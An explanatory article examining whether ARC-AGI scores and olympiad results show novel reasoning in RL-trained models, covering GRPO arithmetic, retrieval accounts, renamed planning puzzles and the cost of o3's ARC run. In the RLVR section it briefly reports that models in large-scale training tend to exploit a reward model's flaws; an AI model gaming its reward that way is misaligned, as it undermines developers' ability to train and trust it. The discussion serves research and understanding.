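# ARC-AGI scores and olympiad mathematics as evidence of novel reasoning in AI models trained by reinforcement learning

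## What do these tests ask, and how are reasoning models trained?

Reasoning models are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long working text before giving an answer. Two tests have been central to the argument over whether such models can solve problems that are new to them. ARC-AGI is a collection of puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly competition for secondary-school students. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from scores on these tests. When OpenAI's model o3 reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the puzzles, described it in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) as a system that could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. Thirteen months later, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, writing for the same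 foundation in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), took later ARC results and the gold-level IMO scores of 2025 as evidence that the models' reasoning depends on how well their training data cover a subject.

Both conclusions rest on a view of language models that François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, sums up as "memorize, fetch, apply". On this view, a model stores many small procedures, fetches the one that matches a question and runs it. A high score on problems designed to be unfamiliar then means either that the newer models do more than fetch and run stored procedures, or that more of the problems are familiar to them than the designers intended.

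### The ARC puzzles

An ARC task has at least two demonstration pairs and one or more test inputs. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The grids are rectangles of up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. The test-taker has to work out the rule from the pairs and build the output grid for each test input, with two attempts at each.

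A small invented task shows what this involves. In the first demonstration pair, the input is a black grid of three rows and three columns with a red cell in the top left corner. In the output, the red cell is in the bottom left corner. Several rules fit: the cell moves down two rows, the whole grid flips upside down, or the cell falls until something stops it. In the second pair, on a grid of the same size, the input has a blue cell at the top of the middle column and a grey cell at the bottom. In the output, the grey cell is in the same place and the blue cell is directly above it, in the middle row. A flip would have put the grey cell at the top, and a move of two rows would have put the blue cell on the grey cell's square, so of these three rules only falling fits both pairs. The test input has four rows and three columns, with a red cell at top left, a green cell at top right and two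 grey cells stacked at the bottom of the right-hand column. The red cell falls to the bottom row and the green cell stops on top of the grey cells. The rows of the answer, from top to bottom, are: black, black, black; black, black, green; black, black, grey; red, black, grey.

Only an exact match counts. An answer with the red cell one row too high fails, even if the solver found the right rule.

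*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, which requires some control over the knowledge and training it starts with. ARC therefore gives every task its own rule, so that there should be nothing to rehearse. It also limits the knowledge a task may require to concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four: object persistence, the effects of contact between objects, simple counting and basic geometry. The invented task above needs only the idea of an object that falls and comes to rest. If the design works, knowing many other procedures gives a model little advantage over a person who has never seen such a puzzle. According to Chollet and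 colleagues, two human testers scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

Chollet listed doubts about whether the design works. He had not measured how much the hidden tasks differed from the public ones, and he thought that many tasks might share concepts, which would let a system benefit from practice after all. Keeping the test tasks unpublished protects against memorised answers but not against shared concepts. ARC Prize keeps one set of tasks fully private. Another is semi-private, meaning that the foundation does not publish the tasks but has shown them to commercial models through their interfaces, at some risk of leakage. o3's score of 87.5% comes from a semi-private set of 100 tasks.

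### The olympiad

The IMO rewards knowledge built up over years, whereas ARC is designed to make stored knowledge useless. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems without books or calculators. The problems cover pre-university algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, for a maximum total of 42. According to the IMO's summary of the contest, full marks require a complete and correct proof, but partial progress can earn partial credit.

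The control is that the IMO uses new problems every year. Under its *Regulations*, each participating country except the host may propose up to six problems, which should be new and must not have been suggested for any other competition. A committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and a jury of team leaders picks the six contest problems from it. Leaders must report any shortlisted problem that they or their teams already know. The shortlist stays confidential until the following year's olympiad is over.

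These precautions make it unlikely that the training data of a model completed before the contest contains the solution to a contest problem, but they do not ensure that the problem requires new methods. The competition dates from 1959, and a student who has worked through decades of past papers knows a large number of lemmas and tricks, many of which will apply again. A language model can store far more of them. A high olympiad score is therefore strong evidence that a model did not recall finished solutions, but much weaker evidence that it did more than skilfully recombine known techniques.

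Marking also differs from ARC's. No answer key can settle whether a proof is complete, so two coordinators agree each score with representatives of the contestant's country, following a marking scheme that the jury has approved. About half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, and the score needed varies from year to year. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google DeepMind's model scored 35 points in 2025 by solving five of the six problems perfectly.

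### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A reasoning model starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, the base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and reinforcement learning uses that variation.

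The term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). In the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the answers. RLVR replaces that model with a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct. The verifier may be a short program that compares the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or it may run the model's code on a set of test cases. A correct answer receives a fixed reward, and any other answer receives none. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop, in which a question is drawn, the model generates several candidate answers, the verifier scores each one, and the model is adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely.

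Take the question of how many positive divisors the number 360 has. The answer is 24. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two end in 24 and six end in some other number. The verifier gives the two correct answers a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones a reward of 0, so the average for the group is 0.25. A widely used method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares every answer with that average:

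adjustment = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58 add up to zero, apart from rounding.

These figures are weights, not changes in probability. The training software calculates a small change to the network's parameters that would make an answer's tokens more likely, then multiplies that change by the answer's weight, so a negative weight makes the tokens less likely. Two mechanisms keep the steps small. Once a token's probability has moved by a set proportion from its value when the answer was sampled, the method stops rewarding further movement in that direction. There is also a separate penalty that grows as the model moves further from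 a reference copy.

The size of the adjustment depends on how rare success is within the group:

| Correct answers out of eight | Weight on each correct answer | Weight on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to adjust | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to adjust |

In a group of eight answers, a single correct one gets the strongest upward push. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. *RePO* (2025) links this limitation to problems that are too easy or too hard for the model. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer about 8% of the time, and a group of 64, the number in the DeepSeekMath experiments, about 47% of the time. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of sampled answers.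 Training can reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally, but researchers disagree about whether repeated rounds build up to abilities that the base model lacked.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same weight. One of the two correct answers might factorise 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiply 4 × 3 × 2 to get 24. The other might list the divisors one by one, miss one, count another twice and reach 24 by luck. Every token in both answers gets +1.73, including the mistakes. A wrong answer that factorises correctly but multiplies incorrectly gets −0.58 even on its correct steps. Over many thousands of questions, sound steps should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so they should gain on balance, even though the reward isn't based on individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* also explores a variant in which a learned model scores each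 step separately.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek ran the loop at full scale to produce R1-Zero. The researchers started from a base model and skipped the usual stage of training on worked solutions, though the base model's pretraining text will have included plenty of human mathematics. They trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, sampling 16 answers to each question. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, with working before the answer. They avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found that a model in large-scale training tends to exploit a reward model's flaws. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

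The model's working text grew longer during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often, in passages where it went back over an earlier step. DeepSeek's researchers describe this as reflection and call the growing length "thinking time". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to such language. They argue that "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace" have led to confused research by suggesting that the text resembles human reasoning steps and shows how the model works. They use the term "intermediate tokens" for what a model writes before its answer, which is more commonly called chain of thought. The reward scheme gives their caution some support, since a verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward the model for accurately recording how it reached that answer.

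*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that RLVR applies only where outputs can be verified objectively, and that even there the reward usually captures a narrow notion of quality. The method is well suited to AIME answers and ARC grids, because a program can compare them with an answer key, but it is harder to apply to olympiad proofs.

### Spending more computation on one problem

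After training, developers can still improve results by using more test-time compute, the computation a model does on a single problem when it is in use. One way is to let the model write a longer text, so that it can try an approach, check it and start again. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 intermediate tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built for longer working, used 138,000. The longer text was not strictly necessary in that case. Length did seem to matter during the training of R1-Zero. When the researchers doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, accuracy and average length both jumped.

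The other way is to sample many answers to the same problem and choose one. Taking the most common of several answers raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time. ARC Prize tested o3 with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024, which raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5% and used about 172 times as much computation.

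Generating many samples helps only if something can pick out a correct one. In an ARC task, the demonstration pairs provide a partial check, because a rule that fails to reproduce them must be wrong. An olympiad problem has no such examples, and two valid proofs rarely match closely enough to be counted as votes for the same answer. For the 2025 contest, Google DeepMind used what Luong and Lockhart call parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before giving a final proof.

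## What do retrieval accounts claim, and what results would count against them?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, believed that language models could only retrieve. In 2024, before reasoning models existed, he proposed a remedy, which was to generate many answers and keep one that passes a check. He and Chollet have since revised their accounts to cover reasoning models, so a result that refutes what either of them wrote about earlier language models may not count against his current position.

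### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns exactly the record stored in it, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word, so it mixes fragments from many sources and cannot guarantee to reproduce any of them. Kambhampati attributes both the models' apparent creativity and their false statements to this mixing. On his account, a model can therefore write sentences that nobody has written before, but it does not do principled reasoning, which often requires a computationally hard search and can establish that an answer is correct.

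It is hard to tell from an answer alone whether it came from memory or reasoning. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" It may have revealed something about the analytical skill of the first candidates who heard it, but it now mostly shows who has practised on lists of interview questions. A language model has seen far more practice questions than any candidate. He also says that a planner needs both knowledge of the available actions and the separate ability to assemble them into a sequence that works when one step interferes with another. A model with only the knowledge can write a wedding plan that looks sensible, because nobody will execute the text line by line.

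He also thinks that training a model on planning problems and their solutions may improve its guesses, but only by turning planning into another memory task. On this view, a higher score after training is not evidence that the model has learned to plan.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also argue that a language model cannot reason in a principled way on its own, because it takes the same time to produce its next token whether the question is trivial or has no general method of solution. This argument is strong against a model that answers at once, but much weaker against a reasoning model, which can spend more computation on one problem than on another.

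### A model that guesses and a program that checks

The same paper proposes a method called LLM-Modulo, in which the model writes a candidate plan and an external verifier simulates it step by step. If an action is impossible at the point where it occurs, or the plan ends without reaching the goal, the software sends the model a new prompt, which may contain only a rejection, one error or a full list of errors. This repeats until a plan passes or the rounds run out. Any plan that passes is correct according to the verifier's description of the task, however poorly the model guesses, but no plan passes unless the model proposes a good one.

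With a standard plan-checking program as the verifier and up to 15 rounds, the loop solved 82% of block-stacking puzzles and 70% of logistics puzzles. It solved only about 10% of block-stacking puzzles when the actions had misleading names. Kambhampati and his co-authors expected this, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan for the verifier to accept.

In 2024 they insisted that the check had to come from outside the model. They had tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where connected points in a network must have different colours, and found it no better at verifying solutions than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers, results got worse because it passed over correct colourings it had already found. Retrieval accounts matter in practice because their proponents use them to argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, will fail in unfamiliar situations.

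### Memorize, fetch, apply

Chollet's account differs in what the model stores. In his ARC Prize post on o3, he describes a language model as a repository of millions of "vector programs". A neural network represents text as lists of numbers, or vectors, and a vector program is a learned operation that turns some vectors into others.

*Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a repost of his comments, gives the example of solving ax + b = c. A language model can store a method for this, as most people did at school, and the method works for equations that never appeared in training, such as 7x + 3 = 24. But Chollet argues that models apply such methods unreliably because they learned them by fitting a smooth function to examples, which is a poor way to represent exact rules.

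A correct answer to an unseen problem is therefore weak evidence against this account, because Chollet's prediction concerns unseen kinds of problem. The "Future of AI" chapter of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a language model as "helpless" when a task has no direct equivalent in its training data. In the reposted comments, however, he thought models might adapt to novelty if someone used them inside a search loop.

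His explanation is that solving a novel task requires both a stock of reusable programs and the ability to recombine them into a new one, and that language models had plenty of programs but lacked this ability. The early ARC-AGI-1 scores support this explanation. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only 5%. Years earlier, simple programs with almost none of GPT-4o's knowledge had scored up to 50% through brute-force search over combinations of grid operations.

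### The renamed planning puzzles

Kambhampati's group made retrieval less useful, without making the problem harder, by renaming the actions and relations in Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, a hand moves one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top of it. Suppose block B sits on block A, and the goal is to have A on B. The plan is to unstack B from A, put down B, pick up A and stack A on B. In the renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, "on" becomes "craves" and the same plan reads "feast B from A, succumb B, attack A, overcome A from B". The prompt states all the rules. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it does not use the words' meanings.

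*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results on 600 such puzzles with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% with the usual names, but no ordinary model reached 5% with the new names. When the prompt also included a translation back to the usual names, GPT-4's score rose only to 10%. The translation should have closed most of the gap if the models could translate first and then plan.

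OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of the first widely known reasoning model, was an exception. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The researchers then replaced the misleading words with random strings, in case the words had entered the training data, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop in the logistics puzzles, from 94% to 52%. The group called earlier models "approximate retrievers" and o1 an "approximate reasoner".

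Other results from the same tests show how approximate it was. o1-preview solved 23.6% of the puzzles that used the usual names and had shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Of 100 puzzles with impossible goals, it identified 27 as unsolvable and produced full, necessarily wrong plans for 54. A planner with a dependable internal check would have rejected those plans. Adding an external verifier improved o1's performance further, so the training had not made LLM-Modulo redundant.

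Later reasoning models' performance fell much less when the names changed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, then made a second version of each task with all names replaced by random strings. Some tasks contained hundreds of blocks. The paper has since been revised to include newer models.

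| Model | Test | Usual names | Changed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 600 Blocksworld puzzles | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 600 Blocksworld puzzles | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 tasks, eight domains | 5.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 360 tasks, eight domains | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 tasks, eight domains | 68.1% | 64.2% |

With the usual names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the strongest conventional planner solved 234. With random names, Gemini solved 231. It also wrote many more intermediate tokens on the renamed tasks, so extra computation partly made up for the loss of meaningful names.

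Retrieval could still explain some of this. In four of the eight domains, Gemini regularly named the original puzzle in its intermediate tokens despite the random strings, apparently recognizing it from its structure alone. If the model could identify the puzzle, it could also draw on solutions it had seen. In the other four domains, it never named the puzzle in its intermediate tokens, yet it solved 134 renamed tasks, compared with 141 under the usual names. Recognition of the whole puzzle therefore cannot account for most of its success. The model may still have relied on general planning methods learned elsewhere.

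Results after renaming also vary between studies. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older non-reasoning model, on 40 Blocksworld puzzles and replaced the names a quarter at a time. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Every puzzle kept the same solution, so the fall must come from the vocabulary. But 40% is far above the near-zero scores of ordinary models on Mystery Blocksworld. The puzzles may have been easier, since half the pool they came from needed four steps or fewer. The estimates are also rough because there were only 40 puzzles.

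The choice of new names matters too. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B with 15 sets of names, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. With one set of random strings, it identified the task as Blocksworld and wrote about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers took this as a sign that some version of the renamed puzzle had been in its training data.

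They then examined the network's internal activity while it worked on the other versions. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the patterns for the same action under different names became more alike, as if the model were replacing each word with its role in the puzzle. Inserting patterns from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new attempts raised accuracy from about a third to as much as 43%, so the patterns were helping to solve the puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only looks up what a word usually means. However, the base model's patterns changed in much the same way when it read text that QwQ had written. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught QwQ to produce the long text that makes this adjustment possible, using a capacity the base model already had.

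### How the accounts changed

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) fits reasoning models into the earlier scheme by changing when the verifier runs. In LLM-Modulo, it runs while the model is in use, and in RLVR, during training. The paper describes this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. The trained model then works without the verifier, but the verifier's past judgments still influence which continuations are likely.

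This preserves much of what Kambhampati wrote about training in 2024. The model's guesses are better because a verifier filtered many similar guesses during training. They are still not guaranteed to be correct, so he and his colleagues continue to recommend checking the final answer externally. But they no longer need to deny that a model can do well alone, even on problems that are new to it, provided that what it learned from the verifier generalizes.

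They also offer a speculative explanation of why intermediate tokens help. Let T be a task and A some additional text. For many tasks there may be an A such that

P(the model solves T when given T and A) > P(the model solves T when given T alone)

Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to write a suitable A. This text only has to turn the prompt into one that the model handles well, perhaps by making it more like problems seen in training. It need not describe valid steps or make sense to a person. A later section covers the experiments behind this idea.

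Chollet conceded more in December 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI's o-series models had fixed the inability to recombine knowledge. He interpreted o3 as a search through possible chains of thought. By January 2026, Chollet and colleagues had set out two conditions under which reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task. The pretraining data must cover the subject well enough, and the task must provide verifiable feedback. Within those limits, they credit the systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle tasks that differ from what they know. They think human reasoning depends less on knowledge.

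The textbook version of the retrieval claim held that a model could solve a problem only if its training data contained a direct equivalent, whereas the 2026 version requires only that the data cover the wider subject. Olympiad mathematics and ARC grids both meet the new conditions, since models have seen a great deal of mathematics and many public ARC tasks, and both kinds of answer can be checked. The 2026 version therefore predicts success on both. To test it, researchers would need a measure of coverage that does not depend on whether the model succeeded.

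### What each hypothesis predicts

The original account holds that models only retrieve, and the revised account holds that they combine retrieval with search. A third hypothesis is that models construct new ideas, meaning concepts or steps that training did not provide. Researchers dispute where a long combination of old ideas becomes a new one, but the three hypotheses predict different results.

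| Observation | Retrieval only | Retrieval plus search | Construction of new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen problems | Success only where one stored procedure fits | Success where known pieces can be combined and a check can pick out the right combination | Success also where training did not supply a necessary piece |
| Extra compute | Small gains, mainly from averaging out slips | Large gains until the pieces or the check run out | Gains continue on some problems where combining known pieces fails |
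| Changed surface form | Steep fall | Partial fall, which longer working can reduce | Little fall once the model has worked out the rules |
| Unfamiliar domains | Almost complete failure | Decline as coverage or feedback gets thinner | Some success despite thin coverage |
| Base model's reach | Base model gives the same answers if sampled often enough | Base model produces every piece, though long combinations may be too rare to sample | Base model never produces some of the necessary pieces |

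Giving models more compute or changing a problem's surface form mainly tests the hypothesis that models only retrieve. The results on renamed puzzles count against that hypothesis, because the strongest models keep most of their score and write more text to do so. These results do little to separate the other two hypotheses, since general planning methods are common in books and code.

The last row needs careful interpretation because search can make a very unlikely answer easy to find. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right once in ten attempts. It will produce the complete solution about once in ten billion attempts. A system that can check each step before moving on needs about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in total. A reasoning model could therefore solve problems that its base model in practice never solves, using only steps that the base model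 can already produce. Stronger evidence of construction would be a crucial step that the base model does not produce even when given all the correct preceding steps.

### How much one result can show

The effect of a result on competing hypotheses depends on how probable each of them made it. The rule is:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result under A ÷ probability of the result under B)

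The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model with a large compute budget scores high on unpublished puzzles, each with its own rule. The numbers below are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses explains the score.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the score if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 60% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 5% |
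| Retrieval plus search | 30% | 0.60 | 0.180 | 71% |
| Construction of new ideas | 10% | 0.60 | 0.060 | 24% |

The products add up to 0.252, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The score was 30 times as probable under retrieval plus search as under retrieval only, so the retrieval-only account goes from the most probable account to an improbable one. The likelihood ratio between search and construction is 1, so search is still three times as probable as construction, as it was before the result.

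The probability of the construction account still rose from 10% to 24%, but only because the probability of the retrieval-only account fell sharply. The score was no more likely under construction than under search.

Contamination would weaken even the case against the retrieval-only hypothesis. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that close relatives of the test puzzles were in the training data, and that a model that only retrieves would then also have a 0.60 chance of the high score. Its overall chance of that score becomes 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136. The likelihood ratio between the search and retrieval-only hypotheses falls from 30 to about 4.4, and the probability that the model only retrieves is 25% instead of 5%.

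More high scores of the same kind would not help decide between search and construction. A different kind of result could, such as a solution that depends on a step the base model never produces, even when given every earlier step. If such a result were five times as probable under construction as under search, the odds would move from 3:1 in favour of search to 5:3 in favour of construction.

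## How did o3 score 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and what did it cost?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented a new reasoning model called o3, and ARC Prize published the model's ARC-AGI-1 scores. It had tested o3 on 100 semi-private tasks at two settings that OpenAI had chosen. With 6 samples per task, o3 scored 75.7% and generated 33.5 million tokens in total. With 1,024 samples per task, it scored 87.5% and generated 5.7 billion tokens. At the prices ARC Prize now applies, the smaller run cost about $26 per task and the larger one about $4,560. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model before its reasoning models, had scored 5%.

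The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) that the scores are not whole numbers because some tasks have more than one test input. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, whose solutions anyone can download, o3 scored 82.8% with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024.

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares o3 with other reasoning models on the semi-private tasks:

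| Model and setting | Score | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low | 20.5% | 7,000 |
| o1, medium | 31% | 13,000 |
| o1, high | 35% | 22,000 |
| o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 57 million |

The o1 rows show one model at three settings, and its score rises as its working text gets longer. With 6 samples, o3 used about 15 times as many tokens per task as o1 did at its highest setting, because it made six attempts that were each about two and a half times as long as o1's. Since no row has the two models using the same amount of computation, we can't tell whether the jump from 35% to 75.7% came more from a better model or from more computation.

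### What 172 times the compute bought

According to ARC Prize, the larger run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, or about 7.4 doublings. The score rose by 11.8 percentage points, about 1.6 points per doubling, and the failure rate fell by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks. That is roughly $38,000 for each extra task, compared with the $5 or so per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

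With only 100 tasks, the scores are imprecise. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the lower score is

√(0.757 × 0.243 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.043, or about 4 percentage points

A 95% interval therefore runs from about 67% to 84%. Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions, but they are enough to rule out chance as the reason for the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. The evidence that extra samples helped is also fairly strong, because both runs used the same tasks and failures fell by about half on the public set too. The public scores were a few points higher than the semi-private ones, but a difference that small could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that o3 had memorised the public solutions.

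ARC Prize did not say how the software chose an answer from the samples, but Mitchell understood it to be a vote. A vote can benefit greatly from more samples even when most of them are wrong. Suppose a model produces the correct grid 10% of the time, no wrong grid appears more than 1% of the time, and the software submits the two most common grids. With 6 samples, the correct grid appears at least twice only 11% of the time. It can also appear once and be picked by luck, which brings the model's success rate to about 23%. With 1,024 samples, the correct grid appears about 100 times and each wrong one about 10 times at most, so the software almost always submits the correct one.

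If the software did use a vote, o3 probably failed most of its individual attempts at many of the tasks it solved only in the larger run. A commenter under *o3*, a December 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, inferred this and concluded that the result involved a good deal of brute force.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the researcher Toby Ord points out that the published charts make it hard to tell o1's gains from those of brute force. Each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the cost, so steeply diminishing returns look like steady progress. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force.

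Blind guessing cannot explain the scores. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, so 1,024 random guesses would find the right one about once in a million tasks. Brute force here has to mean trying many rules, and the model must propose rules worth trying. Mitchell first described the larger run as "brute-force compute" but then preferred the term heuristic search, meaning a search steered towards promising possibilities by something, here a trained network.

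### Why the price changed twice

ARC Prize has estimated the cost of o3's tokens three times, using the same token count. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024, so the foundation used the prices of other models.

| When | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | about $60, as for o1 | $20 | about $3,400 |
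| March 2025 | about $600, as for o1-pro | about $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80, as for o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger run, saying only that it used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one. Ord (2025) argued that o3's expense made its result less impressive, and many readers told him that the price would soon fall. Instead, the March revision raised the cost estimate for the smaller run tenfold, and Ord used the new estimate to infer the $30,000 figure for the larger run. In a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said that o1-pro was a closer match for o3's cost because of the amount of test-time compute, but still only a proxy.

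These figures are what a customer would have paid for the same number of tokens from a different model, not what OpenAI spent. The token count is the safer measure for comparing o3 with other systems, although a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

o3's 6-sample run met the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit and took first place, but the 1,024-sample run exceeded the limit and did not qualify. The larger run's score passed the 85% threshold for the main $600,000 prize, but neither run was eligible because entries had to run offline on the organisers' servers and entrants had to publish their code.

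The amount of computation o3 used affects what its score means, as well as the score's practical value. Mitchell lists three assumptions that had made ARC interesting to her: a solver should need little or no practice on such puzzles, learn each rule from a few demonstrations, and not need much computation. o3 seems to have met the second, but it clearly violated the third by using 57 million tokens, or roughly 43 million words, per puzzle.

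### Program search or one long text

Chollet proposed that o3's chains of thought were programs in ordinary language, which the model wrote and then carried out. For the invented puzzle with the falling cells, such a program might be "Find every cell that is not grey, and move it down until something is in the way." To solve a new puzzle, o3 would search through many possible programs, using what the language model learned in training to choose which ones to try.

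Chollet also speculated that a second model judged the candidates as they developed, perhaps using something like Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero. This method grows a tree of possible continuations and mainly explores the branches that have done well so far. He thought such a search, including abandoned paths, would explain why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

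OpenAI's staff described a simpler method in posts that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *o3, Oh My* (2024). Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. Brandon McKinzie said that they had used a prompt format he wrote down that looked clean, and that the prompt was not the secret to the result. It asked the model to find the common rule that turns an input grid into an output grid.

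Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, used the token counts to argue that o3 did not use tree search (*OpenAI's o3*, Interconnects, 2024). Dividing 57 million tokens by 1,024 samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample, which one model can write as a continuous text. If the software then chose the most common answer, as he thought likely, the samples alone would account for the total.

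The smaller run supports him, since 335,000 tokens divided by 6 samples is also about 56,000 per sample. The larger run seems to have repeated the same procedure more times. However, a fixed-size tree search inside each sample would produce the same match. The counts also match less well on the public set, at about 46,000 tokens per sample in the smaller run and 23,000 in the larger one, and ARC Prize does not explain the difference. McAleese's description of the training doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't cover how the software combined the samples.

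Chollet and Lambert disagree over whether a separate model judged o3's attempts or the model that wrote the text judged them itself. This matters less to the retrieval debate than it may seem, because the retrieval-plus-search account allows for both. A model can search within one long text, without a tree, by proposing a rule, testing it on the demonstration pairs and proposing another if it fails.

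Chollet pointed out two limits of such a search. First, a computer cannot run a program written in ordinary language and check its output against the demonstration pairs, as it can with code. Another model has to judge the program, and it may misjudge unfamiliar material. Such errors could affect the difficult puzzles most.

His second point was that the system depended on human experts to label examples of reasoning. R1-Zero, which was trained without such examples, soon gave reason to doubt this. It scored 14% on the semi-private tasks, close to the 15.8% scored by R1, which did learn from them. Human-labelled reasoning made little difference at that level, and ARC Prize predicted in its analysis that a scaled-up successor to R1-Zero could beat ARC-AGI-1 without it.

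### Practice on the public puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much of the score depended on the training. OpenAI didn't publish such a test either. Critics such as Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime sceptic of language models, said this raised serious questions about the announcement.

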